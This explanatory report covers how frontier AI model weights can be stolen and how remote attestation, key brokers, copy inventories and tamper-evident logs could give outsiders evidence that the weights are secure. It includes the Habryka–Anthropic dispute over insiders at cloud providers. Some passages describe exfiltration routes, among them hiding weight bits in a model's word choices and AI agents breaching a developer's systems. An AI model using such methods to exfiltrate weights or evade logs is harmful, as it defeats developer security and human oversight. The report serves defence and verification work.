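# Remote attestation and tamper-evident access logs as evidence that AI model weights are secure

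## How weights are stolen, and what outsiders can check today

Model weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training. A large language model has billions of them, and anyone with a copy of the files that contain them can run the model. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI keep the weights of their best models secret and sell only access to the models' outputs. They say they guard the files closely, and regulators, customers and foreign governments mostly have to trust that they do.

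Remote attestation and tamper-evident logs are computer security techniques that could replace some of that trust with evidence. In remote attestation, a machine sends a distant party a report on its hardware and software, with a signature rooted in the hardware. A tamper-evident log lets anyone who checks it detect an altered or deleted entry. Both techniques are older than large language models, but applying them to weights is recent and in places still a proposal. How much evidence they can provide about theft depends on how the weights would be stolen.

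### Why a copy is enough

Security engineers call the unauthorized copying of weights out of the developer's control exfiltration. The original weights stay in place and the developer's service runs as before, so the theft itself gives nobody a reason to look.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American policy research organisation RAND, is the usual starting point on the subject and draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. It argues for concentrating on the weights largely because of cost. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, while RAND put the price of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). Someone who steals the weights avoids the training cost and pays only to run the model. The thief also needs computers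 and the model's architecture, the structure the weights fit into, but may be able to infer the architecture from the weights.

The thief also escapes supervision. A developer can watch for misuse and ban accounts when a model runs on its own servers. If the developer publishes the weights, making the model "open-weight", users can run it on their own hardware and strip out its safety training, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* explains. Theft lets one unknown party do the same. The developer cannot take the weights back, either. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak of a leading model, and arguably two, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024.

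A rival can also imitate a model without its weights, by sending it huge numbers of questions and training its own model on the answers. This is called distillation, though people often call it theft too. According to Infobae's *Anthropic acusa a empresas chinas de utilizar Claude en secreto* (2026), Anthropic accuses at least seven Chinese laboratories of this and attributes 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone. If the accusation is right, Alibaba obtained training data for imitating Claude's behaviour, but not a copy of Claude's weights. Evidence about who can read the weights has little bearing on distillation, because the servers are answering questions as they normally do.

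The defender's one advantage is the size of the weights. Frontier models take up terabytes, and RAND expects that to make copying easier to notice or prevent. A hypothetical developer has one model of 1 terabyte (TB), or 1,000 gigabytes (GB), and runs it for customers on 1,000 inference servers (inference is the ordinary use of a trained model). Each server sends out 1 GB of replies a day, for a total of 1,000 GB, or roughly 170 billion English words at six bytes a word. The developer encrypts the weights on disk. To load them, a server must request the decryption key from a key broker, a service that hands out the key once its conditions are met. Each server does this three times a day, so the broker handles 3,000 requests a day, or about 1.1 million a year.

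In this example the replies that leave on an ordinary day contain as many bytes as the whole model.

### The routes out

RAND lists 38 ways to steal model weights, grouped into nine categories, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them against various kinds of real systems. They can be summarized as a handful of routes.

Network intrusion is the familiar way to steal weights. An attacker gets into one machine by exploiting a software flaw or stealing a password, then works towards the machines that hold the weights. The first machine can be far from the target. Attackers breached LastPass, a password manager, through a media program on an employee's home computer, using a flaw that had been fixed in an update more than two years earlier. In October 2026 a security start-up named Cathedral got into Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in third-party business software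 and read salary data, meeting transcripts and Slack messages, according to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*. In July three researchers from Hacktron AI had gone from OpenAI's public developer forum to its internal code repository in under 72 hours, spending less than $3,000 on AI usage, according to Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026). Neither group is known to have reached any weights.

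Insiders can steal weights without breaking in. RAND's interviewees disagreed on many points but generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk. An employee may act out of a grudge, for a bribe or under extortion, and a state can place a candidate in the hiring process. Anthropic lists several of these dangers in its IPO prospectus, including staff under outside pressure and applicants with false identities, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Some insiders also have what RAND calls "break glass" access, an emergency or legal-compliance override that can give access to every relevant encryption key. They may work in the legal department and have no special training in security.

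Many developers rent their machines from a cloud operator, which creates another way for weights to be stolen. A rented server is usually a virtual machine, one of several that a program called a hypervisor runs on the same hardware. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that in a standard setup the hypervisor manages the memory of each virtual machine and can therefore read it. Encrypting the disk does not prevent this, because the weights have to be readable in memory while the model runs. A dishonest employee of the operator, or an intruder who controls its systems, can copy them from there.

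Anyone who can physically reach the machine gains similar powers. RAND describes USB cables with a hidden remote-control chip that sell for $180, and "cold boot" attacks, in which someone freezes memory chips with liquid nitrogen so that the encryption keys in them survive a restart. An attacker can also install a device and wait for a legitimate user to unlock the data. The most extreme attacks on RAND's list are armed break-ins and military takeovers.

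Attackers can also steal copies that nobody is guarding. Developers make backups, training runs leave checkpoints (snapshots of the half-trained model), and a researcher may make a temporary copy and forget it. RAND's examples come from other industries but apply easily to model weights. Attackers took Uber user data from backups in a less secure environment, and in 2023 Microsoft exposed 38 TB of confidential data, 38 times the size of the example model, to the public through one access token with overly broad permissions.

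The last route is the model's own output, which the developer cannot block because customers pay for it. A language model picks each word from several plausible candidates, and malicious code on an inference server can use those picks to encode the weight file. Where two words fit equally well, one stands for 0 and the other for 1. The thief, posing as a customer, collects the replies and reassembles the bits. The text reads normally and the volume of traffic does not change. Outsiders with no code on the server can use a weaker version of this method, because every ordinary answer also reveals a little about the weights. Researchers have recovered one component, the embedding matrix, from several OpenAI models through ordinary paid access. RAND's experts disagreed about whether anyone could extract a whole model that way, with opinions ranging from very easy to obviously infeasible.

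Attackers can combine these routes. Side-channel attacks, which infer secrets from a machine's power use or radio emissions, are generally too slow to extract a terabyte of data, but they could extract an encryption key, which is only a few dozen bytes long. A thief with a forgotten encrypted backup and its key can obtain the model without touching an inference server. RAND notes more generally that strength against one category of attack does not make up for a gap in another. The same must hold for evidence, since proof that nobody used one route is of limited use if there are eight others.

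### RAND's five security levels

RAND sorts defences by the attacker that they should withstand. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks that the system can likely thwart | A typical measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | An access log; encryption of weights where practical |
| SL2 | Most opportunistic attacks by professionals | A log of all sensitive interactions; monitoring of weight copies |
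| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Access to weights only through software that hinders copying |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Encryption of weights in use; hardware protection for the logs |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weight storage on a completely isolated network |

RAND says only that one could "plausibly" claim an SL5 system would hold, which is weaker than the table's heading, and in 2024 it judged SL5 out of reach. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) begins to turn that level into a data-centre standard. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks SL3 down into 262 controls against 31 attack vectors. A developer could introduce these controls step by step within six to twelve months.

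The levels are widely used, but they are estimates. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the higher levels. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against all attackers, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND says its lists are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. A developer that claims "SL4" is therefore making a prediction about attackers that no tool can confirm directly. Outsiders can at most check whether particular measures are in place and working.

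### What outsiders receive now

Outsiders mostly rely on the developer's own statements in safety frameworks, risk reports and press releases. The Cathedral case shows the limits of such statements. Anthropic confirmed the intrusion into a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said that the intruders had not accessed source code or model weights and that its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it. This may well be true, but the public has nothing to compare with Anthropic's account of its own monitoring. Cathedral is not a neutral source either. Infobae points out that it sells AI-based security to the American government and to companies, so an alarming report helps promote its business.

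Business customers can usually ask for more, starting with a SOC 2 report. For this report, an accounting firm examines the company's controls, such as its rules and mechanisms for granting and withdrawing access, against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date, while a Type II report also covers whether they worked over a period, commonly three to twelve months. The company writes the description of the system being examined, so it has considerable influence over whether the report covers the cluster that holds the weights.

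Even a Type II report relies on samples. For a control that operates many times a day, an auditor will commonly test a few dozen instances. Suppose that ten of the example developer's 1.1 million yearly key requests came from a thief, and that the auditor drew forty requests at random. The sample would include one of the ten about once in 2,700 audits. Auditors also look at how the company designed the control and whether anyone supervises it. Sampling is useful for checking whether a control generally works, but it is poorly suited to detecting a thief who needs to succeed only once.

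ISO 27001 is an international standard for managing information security. An accredited body certifies that a company assesses its risks, assigns responsibilities and reviews its own performance, then returns for shorter audits each year and a full one every third year. The certificate covers this management system and does not show which software was running on a given server on a given day. Much can also change between visits, and an inspector can miss failures that occur only intermittently. For example, one expert told RAND that automated tests find about 300 unintended communications a year on classified networks that are supposed to have no connection to the internet.

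Penetration tests come closest to showing whether weights can be stolen, because a hired team actually tries to break in. The team works within an agreed scope for an agreed number of weeks, and outsiders may see a summary with the details removed. If the team fails, the result shows only that this team could not get in with the tools and time it had. In the Cathedral case, TechRadar reports, the company's human researchers tried for several days without success, and then its AI agents got in within 12 hours. If the test had stopped after the human attempt, the summary would have reported no break-in.

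The documents still have some value. SL1 and SL2 consist largely of fundamentals, such as prompt software updates and multifactor login, and conventional audits are a reasonable way to find out whether a company has neglected them. Above SL2, outsiders would want continuous evidence that covers every machine and every access, and that they can check without relying on the developer's honesty.

### The building blocks

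*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), a report by Miles Brundage and colleagues on how AI developers could make claims that others can verify, made an early case for getting such evidence from hardware. It singled out the guarantee that a model will never leave a particular chip as particularly promising. At the time, protected environments existed on general-purpose processors but hardly at all on the specialised chips that run large models, and the report urged industry and academia to build them. That has partly happened. Nvidia's H100 chip has a confidential mode and can attest to its own state, though Gloria Z notes that frontier models are too large to fit in a single protected environment. Apple, WhatsApp and Google already run services on this kind of technology to show users that the company cannot read their data, and protecting weights uses much the same technology.

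A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The hash function SHA-256 turns a file of any size, even the whole 1 TB model, into 32 bytes. The same file always gives the same hash, changing a single weight gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to make two files with the same SHA-256 hash. Finding two such files can become practical as a hash function ages. In 2012 researchers discovered that attackers had exploited weaknesses in MD5, an older function, to forge a certificate with Microsoft's signature.

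A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The owner keeps the private key secret and signs messages with it, and anyone can check a signature with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that someone with the private key signed exactly those bytes. It does not show that the message is true or that the signer was the owner, since a thief with the key can produce equally valid signatures.

Encryption at rest protects files on a disk, so a stolen disk is useless without the key. This protection ends when a server loads the model, because ordinary processors compute on readable data. Encryption in use narrows this gap by having the processor encrypt whatever it writes to memory and decrypt it only inside the chip, when a computation needs it. The industry calls the combination confidential computing, and it was one of two points on which RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed. They called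 it a strategic next step for weight security, though not yet ready for production in mid-2024.

The part of the processor that does this is a trusted execution environment (TEE), also called a secure enclave. It keeps code and data hidden from the machine's operator and can report what it is running. The operator's software still allocates memory to it but can see only encrypted data and the pattern of memory accesses. RAND's short guide, *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, repeats one vendor's claim that enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access, but *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* acknowledged in 2020 that researchers had broken some. A TEE also protects data only while the data stay inside it, so the hardware does not stop an approved program from sending the weights to another server.

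Remote attestation lets a distant party find out what a TEE has loaded. At launch, the hardware computes a hash of the firmware and software, called the measurement, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified as belonging to that chip. The recipient checks the signature and compares the measurement with the hash of the approved software, called the reference value. In the example, a key broker could require a match before releasing the key. Accountants use "attestation" more loosely for SOC 2 reports, and RAND's guide uses it for documents about a model's fairness or performance. A signed hash from a chip is a much narrower claim, and a computer can check it in a fraction of a second.

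A tamper-evident log lets outsiders check a record of events, much as attestation lets them check a machine. The log's keeper publishes hashes that depend on all the entries to date, so anyone with an earlier hash can detect a later change to an old entry. An insider can still delete the log but cannot do so unnoticed. However, the log does not show accesses that were never entered.

Three parties deal with this evidence. The developer supplies it, which in the example means attestation reports from 1,000 servers and a log with 3,000 new key requests a day. The verifier is the party or program that checks the signatures, measurements and hashes. The relying party acts on the verifier's result. It may be a regulator that must approve a release, an auditor, an insurer that sets a premium, or a foreign government that wants to know whether a rival's model is likely to leak. One organisation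 can be both verifier and relying party, but if the developer runs the only verifier, the relying party has to take the developer's word for the result. All three depend on the chip's manufacturer, because the chain of certificates behind every attestation ends with the manufacturer's key.

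## Stating the claim and listing every copy of the weights

A developer that writes "our weights are secure" has not specified which files it means, whom it protects them from, or over what period. Only the stolen model turning up somewhere would prove the sentence false, and a careful thief would keep it hidden. Outsiders can test only narrower claims. The five below, each with dates, cover most of what people mean by "secure".

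| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Observation that would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The inventory lists every copy of the weights | A signed inventory that agrees with training records and an independent search of storage | A weight file missing from the inventory |
| Only listed machines decrypt the weights | The key broker's records, compared with certificates that identify each chip | A key sent to an unlisted machine, or readable weights anywhere else |
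| Those machines run approved software | Attestation reports with measurements that match the reference values | A machine that received a key although its measurement matched no reference value |
| The log contains every release of a key | A tamper-evident log that agrees with the servers' restart records | A server running the model without a matching log entry |
| No more than a stated amount of data can leave | Meter readings on the outgoing links, and test transfers that the limit stopped | A reading or a test transfer above the limit |

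The listed machines make up the attested perimeter, the set of machines that may decrypt the weights and must all pass attestation.

The easiest test is often to compare records from two different systems. The example developer's log should gain 3,000 entries a day, one for each time a server loads the model. If the log has 3,000 entries for a day but the servers' own records show 3,010 restarts, ten key releases are missing from the log. If the log has 3,010 entries but the servers restarted only 3,000 times, something other than a normal start requested ten keys. In either case, the developer has to explain the difference.

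The claims also depend on one another. An unencrypted checkpoint on a forgotten disk can be read without a key, so even perfect evidence for the other claims would not show that this copy is secure.

### Naming the adversary

A developer also has to name the attacker, because evidence that is convincing against one attacker can be useless against another. In the draft SL5 standard, Thiergart and colleagues assume operations comparable to 1,000 experts working for years, with budgets of up to $1 billion and the infrastructure of a state. The attacker's position affects how convincing the evidence is at least as much as the budget does.

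If the attacker is an outside intruder, the developer can produce all the evidence itself, because it wants accurate records as much as anyone does. The main technical requirement is that someone who breaks into a server cannot also rewrite the log.

An employee may run the log or approve the software, so the developer has to arrange its systems so that nobody can both open the weights and edit the record of that access. The SL5 draft requires two people to authorise operations on weights, at least one of them from the most thoroughly vetted group of staff. Anthropic (2026), on the page where it tracks changes to its safety policy, describes a plan from October 2024 to replace standing high-privilege access to weights with temporary access, which staff would get after giving a justification and obtaining approval.

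A cloud operator controls the hypervisor, the disks and the building. Reports from the operator's management software are of little use if the operator is dishonest, so the evidence has to come from the chips, and the key broker has to run out of the operator's reach. Because the developer is still honest in this scenario, it can set the reference values and keep the log.

If the relying party suspects the developer itself of supplying false evidence, the developer can no longer be the only party that holds the decryption key, controls the log and reviews the reference values. A developer might want to hide a theft before selling shares, or run part of its fleet unprotected to save money. If it alone holds the key, it can decrypt the weights on any machine without logging it. If it alone controls the log, it can show one version to a regulator and another to an insurer. If nobody else reviews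 the reference values, it can approve a program that sends the weights to an outside server, and every attestation will still match.

Each of these powers needs a second party. The developer can split the key so that no release happens without an outsider's share. An independent party, called a witness, can countersign the state of the log, and a reviewer who has read the code can approve the reference values. But the example broker hands out a key every 29 seconds on average, so the outside keyholder would have to automate its consent. The keyholder could also shut down the service by withholding consent.

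Dividing the keys does not address any copy the developer made beforehand, and the developer held the weights in readable form when it trained the model. If the developer is dishonest, the completeness of the inventory is probably the hardest of the five claims to support.

### Counting the copies

An inventory needs a rule for what counts as a copy. A sensible rule counts any file from which someone could run the model or something nearly as capable, but not models distilled from it, which have their own weights.

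Suppose the example developer trained its model for 90 days and kept one checkpoint a day. It then made 12 fine-tuned versions, which are copies trained further for a particular purpose, and a compressed version of each of its 13 finished models. Two backup sites hold all these files. Researchers keep eight working copies on their own clusters, and two partner clouds each store the final model in five regions.

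| Kind of copy | Stored files in the example | Why a developer may miss it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Final model | 1 | It is the one copy that everybody remembers |
| Training checkpoints | 90 | Nobody needs most of them after training |
| Fine-tuned versions | 12 | Their hashes differ from that of the original |
| Compressed versions | 13 | They are much smaller than the original |
| Backups at two sites | 232 | They outlive the files that they duplicate |
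| Research clusters | 8 | Researchers make them for a short task |
| Partner clouds | 10 | Another company manages the disks |

One model has become 366 stored files, in addition to the readable copies in the memory of 1,000 servers.

These files differ in value to a thief. A checkpoint from the first week of training is of little use, while one from the last day is nearly as good as the finished model. Compression can reduce each weight from 16 bits to 4, often with a modest loss of ability, which shrinks the example model from 1 TB to 250 GB. A developer that watches only for transfers of 1 TB could therefore miss the theft of a compressed copy.

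Searching by hash finds only exact duplicates, so it misses fine-tuned versions and any file encrypted under a new key. The developer therefore has to build the list in two ways. First, from training onward, every program that writes weights records the new file's hash, location, encryption key and source file. Second, a separate team searches every disk for large files and compares the storage that cloud providers bill for with the storage that the listed files account for. Unexplained space of 250 GB or more is worth investigating, although an insider could evade the search by splitting a file into small pieces.

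Research clusters are hard to inventory because copies appear there without anyone deciding to make them. A program may cache the weights on a local disk, and a crashing machine may write its whole memory to a file for later diagnosis. On a partner cloud, the operator may duplicate its customers' disks for reliability while the developer sees only one file. Some listed files may be decoys, since the October 2024 plan on Anthropic's page includes fake model weights to bait intruders. A search team therefore needs a way to tell decoys from forgotten copies without revealing to everyone else which files are fake.

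Encrypting weights as soon as they are created makes the copies easier to list. If training machines write weights to disk only in encrypted form, and the broker releases keys only to machines inside the perimeter, a forgotten backup is useless to whoever finds it. The developer then needs a complete list of only the readable copies and the keys. This list is much shorter, but a search for large files won't find a stray key. The developer also has to deal with any copies it made before adopting this rule.

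Each running server must still be matched to a listed file, because it could be running a version that nobody entered in the inventory. Anthropic has reported a prototype that runs on its production systems and checks whether outputs come from a specific set of weights. Such a check would match a server to an inventory entry, but it would not reveal other copies elsewhere.

### Weight Enclaves as a perimeter

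With the files listed, the developer has to decide which machines may open them. The draft by Thiergart and colleagues offers a worked answer in what it calls Weight Enclaves. (These are whole groups of machines, unlike the secure enclave inside a single processor.)

Each Weight Enclave sits in one physical facility. All work that needs direct access to a protected model's weights takes place inside an enclave, including training, inference, fine-tuning and research into the model's internal workings. The larger SL5 Network surrounds the enclaves and has no connection to any outside network. Researchers and AI models can try out new code there, on machines that do not hold the protected weights.

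Machines inside an enclave run only code that the organisation has tested and signed. The draft bans interactive programming there, so a researcher cannot open a session and type commands. The AI chips must verify each other's identity and software before they exchange data, and each chip, not its host computer, controls which parts of the chip's memory the host may read. No network cable may link two enclaves directly. A hardware cap limits the data that leaves each enclave, and larger transfers travel on encrypted disks. People who enter without an escort need the highest of five levels of vetting, and two authorised people must be present at all times.

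This definition gives an auditor violations to look for, such as a machine that holds weights outside an enclave, an unsigned program inside an enclave, or a cable between two enclaves.

The draft also leaves gaps for the developer to fill. The developer itself uses capability thresholds to designate the "covered models" that need this protection, and it would have to specify whether a late checkpoint or a compressed version counts. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether separation should be by rack, room or building. The developer's own chief security officer or site security manager certifies the facility. The draft lists the value of such self-certification among its open questions, but it is presumably worth little to a relying party that suspects the developer.

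The example developer could not adopt the design as it stands, because its 1,000 servers answer customers all day and the SL5 Network has no publicly accessible parts. The network is intended mainly for a laboratory whose models mostly do internal research. The developer could still borrow the single facility, the signed code and the ban on interactive sessions, and replace the complete isolation with a gateway that passes only requests and replies. This perimeter would be weaker, and the developer should say so. Few developers are likely to have a stronger one. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, which describes the group behind the standard, current best practice at frontier developers does not reach SL5.

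### The 2025 dispute over insiders at cloud providers

A public argument about Anthropic shows what happens when a developer names its adversaries but describes one of them unclearly. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) sets out which safeguards its models need as they become more capable. Anthropic first applied one level of these safeguards, AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), to a released model with Claude Opus 4 (*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). The policy promised that Anthropic would be "highly protected" against most attackers who try to steal weights, and it listed corporate espionage teams among them.

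Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force from 14 May 2025, also placed "sophisticated insiders" outside the standard, defining them as insiders who have persistent access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. The previous version had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

In November 2025 Oliver Habryka published *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* on the forum LessWrong. He inferred from Claude's availability in many cloud regions that its weights were in a large number of ordinary Amazon, Google and Microsoft data centres. He argued that an executive at one of these companies could order a team to steal them. The team could alter the access records, or route a new server request to a machine of its choosing, and then read the weights from memory. He doubted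 that Anthropic had cameras on the machines or records of physical access that the provider could not falsify. Habryka thought such a theft unlikely, and put the chance that any of the three companies would consider an attempt worth the risk within a year at around 6%. He objected that Anthropic had promised protection against corporate espionage teams without making an exception for teams at these companies.

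Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections in all its cloud environments and that he could not discuss particular partnerships. Holden Karnofsky, also of Anthropic, first answered that the May update had put this threat outside the policy. Habryka objected that almost everyone he had asked took "insiders" to mean people who work at Anthropic. He estimated that counting everyone at the cloud companies with access to the machines would raise the number of sophisticated insiders from 50–100 to 2,000–3,000.

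Karnofsky then explained that he had been thinking of people with authorised access to the weights, not of everyone who could reach the machines. Later in the discussion he said that, as he understood it, the standard did cover partner employees with only physical access, and his impression was that Anthropic was highly protected against them. He added that he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had vetted its partners. This is a considerable change, because if the policy covers these employees, Anthropic's compliance depends on whether its protection against them works, whereas otherwise it needs no evidence about them.

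The participants disagreed just as much on that technical question. One pointed to Amazon's Nitro System, which by design gives no Amazon employee a way to read customers' data, and to a review in which the security firm NCC Group found no gaps that would undermine Amazon's claims. On this view, someone standing next to a server is still far from being able to read its memory. Another argued that Anthropic could make up for hardware weaknesses with other controls, such as guarded buildings, supervision of the provider's staff and keys released only when needed, and that Habryka had not shown these to be inadequate. Habryka answered that attackers with unlimited access to hardware have a long record of success. He also cited Anthropic's own paper on confidential inference, which lists protections that he said most data centres lacked.

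Habryka seems to have the stronger argument about hardware in general. Thiergart and colleagues note that the makers of commercial AI chips with confidential computing exclude physical attacks from their threat models. But that does not show that a team could have robbed these particular data centres unnoticed, and the defenders' case relied on controls that outsiders could not see.

Anthropic could have settled the argument about words with one sentence saying whether employees of cloud providers are insiders. Habryka proposed either such a definition or an explicit exception for the large providers. The technical argument needed evidence of the kinds in the table of claims:

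- a list of the data centres and machines that held Claude's weights
- attestation reports from those machines, and proof that the provider did not control the key broker
- records of physical access with a countersignature from someone outside the provider
- a trial in which an independent team, with the access of a data-centre manager, tried to extract a decoy model from a working rack

The trial would have been the most informative, since a successful extraction would have refuted the claim that the weights were protected. A failed attempt would have been weaker evidence for the claim, as with any penetration test. An auditor could have examined all four in confidence and published only the conclusion, which would have respected Clinton's silence about partnerships.

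Karnofsky said at the time that he would press for a clearer policy. Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in February 2026, but its published summaries of that version and the three that followed by May do not mention insiders at cloud providers. The meaning of ASL-3 still matters because, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic commits to at least ASL-3 protection once models reach its thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, whatever its competitors do. Anthropic has also reported that it built prototypes of isolated environments for its main work and planned to run inference in such environments soon. Most of the effort went into measuring how much isolation would reduce productivity, and Anthropic said it had not focused on comparable physical security.

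## Attesting a machine before it receives the decryption key

After a developer decides which machines may decrypt its weights, it has to enforce that decision. In the example, servers request the decryption key 3,000 times a day, and the key broker's only information about a server is what arrives over the network. An attacker who controls the server's ordinary software can send the broker any message, so the broker needs evidence from a part of the machine the attacker does not control.

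The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, published a general description of the procedure as RFC 9334, *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues. The document lists protecting machine learning models among the typical uses. In its example, a manufacturer sells devices that contain an encrypted model and releases the key only to devices that pass attestation, so that even the customer who owns the device cannot read the model. A developer can likewise release the key to its own servers only after they pass attestation.

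### One server's start

Server 417 has eight accelerators, the specialised chips that do the model's arithmetic, and a host processor with a TEE. The 1 TB model is too large for one accelerator, so each holds an eighth of it, or 125 GB.

When the server powers on, the host processor first runs a small program that the manufacturer permanently built into the chip. Nothing measures this program, so the verifier has to trust it. The manufacturer also put a secret in the chip and issued a certificate for the signing key that the chip derives from that secret. Engineers call this combination the hardware root of trust.

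The first program hashes the second before starting it, the second hashes the third, and so on. This is called measured boot. It works only if no program can alter the hash that its predecessor took of it, so the hardware keeps the hashes in a register that software cannot overwrite. Software can only "extend" the register, by this rule:

$$R_{\text{new}} = H(R_{\text{old}} \parallel m)$$

Here *R* is the content of the register, *m* is the hash of the program about to start, *H* is the hash function, and the two bars mean that the values are joined end to end. With SHA-256, the hardware joins two 32-byte values and hashes the result into a new 32-byte value. The register starts at zero. Server 417 loads its firmware, a bootloader (the program that starts the operating system), the operating system and the inference program. If their hashes are *m*₁ to *m*₄, the register ends at:

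$$R_4 = H(H(H(H(0 \parallel m_1) \parallel m_2) \parallel m_3) \parallel m_4)$$

Suppose an attacker has replaced the operating system. The bootloader is still genuine, so it extends the register with the hash of the malicious system before starting it. The malicious system can then extend the register any number of times, but it would have to find a value that brings the register to *R*₄, and nobody knows a practical way to do that. Restarting the machine clears the register, but it also starts the chain again from the manufacturer's program.

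The verifier cannot tell from the final value which program changed, so the server also sends a list of the individual hashes. The verifier repeats the calculation to check that the list produces the signed value. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes a version in which a security chip called a Trusted Platform Module holds the registers. Birkholz and colleagues point out that such a chip depends on other components to supply the right hashes, since it does not inspect anything itself. The TEEs in AMD's and Intel's server processors keep comparable measurements inside the processor.

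Once the inference program is running in the TEE, it contacts the broker. The broker replies with a challenge, a random number that it will accept only once and only briefly, perhaps for a minute. The program generates a new key pair for this start and keeps the private key in the TEE. It then asks the host processor for a signed report that contains the measurements, the firmware versions, and a hash of the challenge and the new public key. Each accelerator signs a separate report that covers its own firmware and settings and includes the challenge. The broker receives nine signed reports for each start, or 27,000 a day.

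For each report, the verifier checks the signature, follows the certificates from the chip's key up to the manufacturer's root key, and checks whether the manufacturer has revoked any of them. It compares the measurements with the reference values. It also checks that debugging is off, because debug mode lets an operator watch the program run.

The verifier should also look up all nine chips in the developer's inventory, because a manufacturer's certificate shows only that a chip is genuine. A genuine chip in a thief's possession, running the approved software, would pass every other check. Birkholz and colleagues say that a verifier can narrow its trust to particular devices because anyone who physically possesses a device can attack it in additional ways.

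The broker must make sure that the decryption key goes to the machine it checked. If it sent the key to whoever delivered valid reports, an attacker could start an honest server, present its reports as their own and collect the key. To prevent this, the signed report includes a hash of a public key that the TEE generated. The broker encrypts its reply with that public key, and only the TEE has the matching private key, so the server's ordinary software can pass the reply along but cannot read it. If an attacker substituted another public key, its hash would not match the one in the report.

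The challenge prevents anyone from reusing an old report. Without it, an attacker who had recorded a report and later obtained the matching private key could present that report after the machine had changed. The approved program also has to tie the accelerators to this server, which it does by opening an encrypted session with each one and checking that the chip at the other end is the one that signed the report.

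The broker can now release the key. Developers commonly use envelope encryption, in which a data key encrypts the weights and a second key, which stays with the broker, encrypts the data key. The server sends the encrypted data key along with its reports, and the broker decrypts it and re-encrypts it for the TEE. The broker never handles the terabyte of weights, and the developer can replace the broker's key without re-encrypting them. Before replying, the broker should record the release in the access log. The server then decrypts the weights and passes them to the accelerators.

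### Who checks the reports

The IETF's architecture gives names to the roles in this exchange.

| Role | Who fills it in the example |
| --- | --- |
| Attester | Server 417, with its host processor and eight accelerators |
| Endorser | The chip makers, whose certificates vouch for the signing keys |
| Reference value provider | The chip makers for firmware, the developer for the inference program |
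| Verifier | The program that checks the nine reports |
| Relying party | The key broker, which releases or withholds the key |
| Owners of the verifier and the relying party | The staff who write the rules for each |

A regulator is also a relying party, but it acts on results accumulated over months, while the broker acts on a single result within seconds. The staff in the last row deserve as much scrutiny as the hardware, because anyone who can edit the broker's rules can add their own machine and decrypt the weights, and every signature will still be valid.

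Birkholz and colleagues describe two ways of routing the evidence. In the "passport" model, the server sends its reports to a verifier, receives a signed result and shows it to the broker. In the "background check" model, the server sends its reports to the broker, which forwards them to a verifier and waits for the result. The broker can also contain the verifier and check the reports itself.

A developer must either check the evidence itself or accept someone else's verdict. Nvidia runs an online service that checks a GPU's attestation report and returns a signed token with the result. It also publishes software that customers can use to check the report on their own machines.

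Accepting the token is much easier than checking the evidence directly, because evidence formats are complicated and differ between manufacturers. A 2026 draft on reference values, summarized in the IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts*, treats it as unrealistic to expect every relying party to be able to appraise evidence. A broker that checks signatures incorrectly can also release the key to a malicious program. But if the developer relies on the token, its servers cannot start while the manufacturer's service is down, and the developer has to trust the staff and computers behind that service.

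A developer that checks the reports independently no longer depends on the online verdict, but still relies on the manufacturer's root key, list of revoked certificates and reference values for firmware.

To provide evidence of weight security, the developer should probably check the attestation reports itself instead of relying on the manufacturer's service, and keep them. An auditor who receives only a token from that service can confirm that it approved server 417 on a certain day. With the nine original reports, the auditor can repeat the whole check or apply a stricter rule than the developer did. If researchers announce in March that a firmware version was unsafe, the auditor can search the January reports for it. The developer also has to store the certificates and revocation lists from the day of each report, since these change.

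Software updates complicate attestation because every new version of the inference program has a new hash, and any system that compares hashes directly must be given the new value first. A draft submitted to the IETF describes this as a possible obstacle to adoption. It proposes that a broker examine the changing evidence and give the server a stable credential, so that updates don't affect the other systems. In the example, only the broker would need to be told that the developer had updated the inference program.

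### The design by Anthropic and Pattern Labs

Habryka cited the paper *Confidential Inference Systems* in the dispute about cloud providers. Anthropic wrote it with Pattern Labs, an AI security company, and published it in June 2025. The paper contains a reference design and a list of risks, and does not describe a system that Anthropic operates. It covers only inference, not training or backups.

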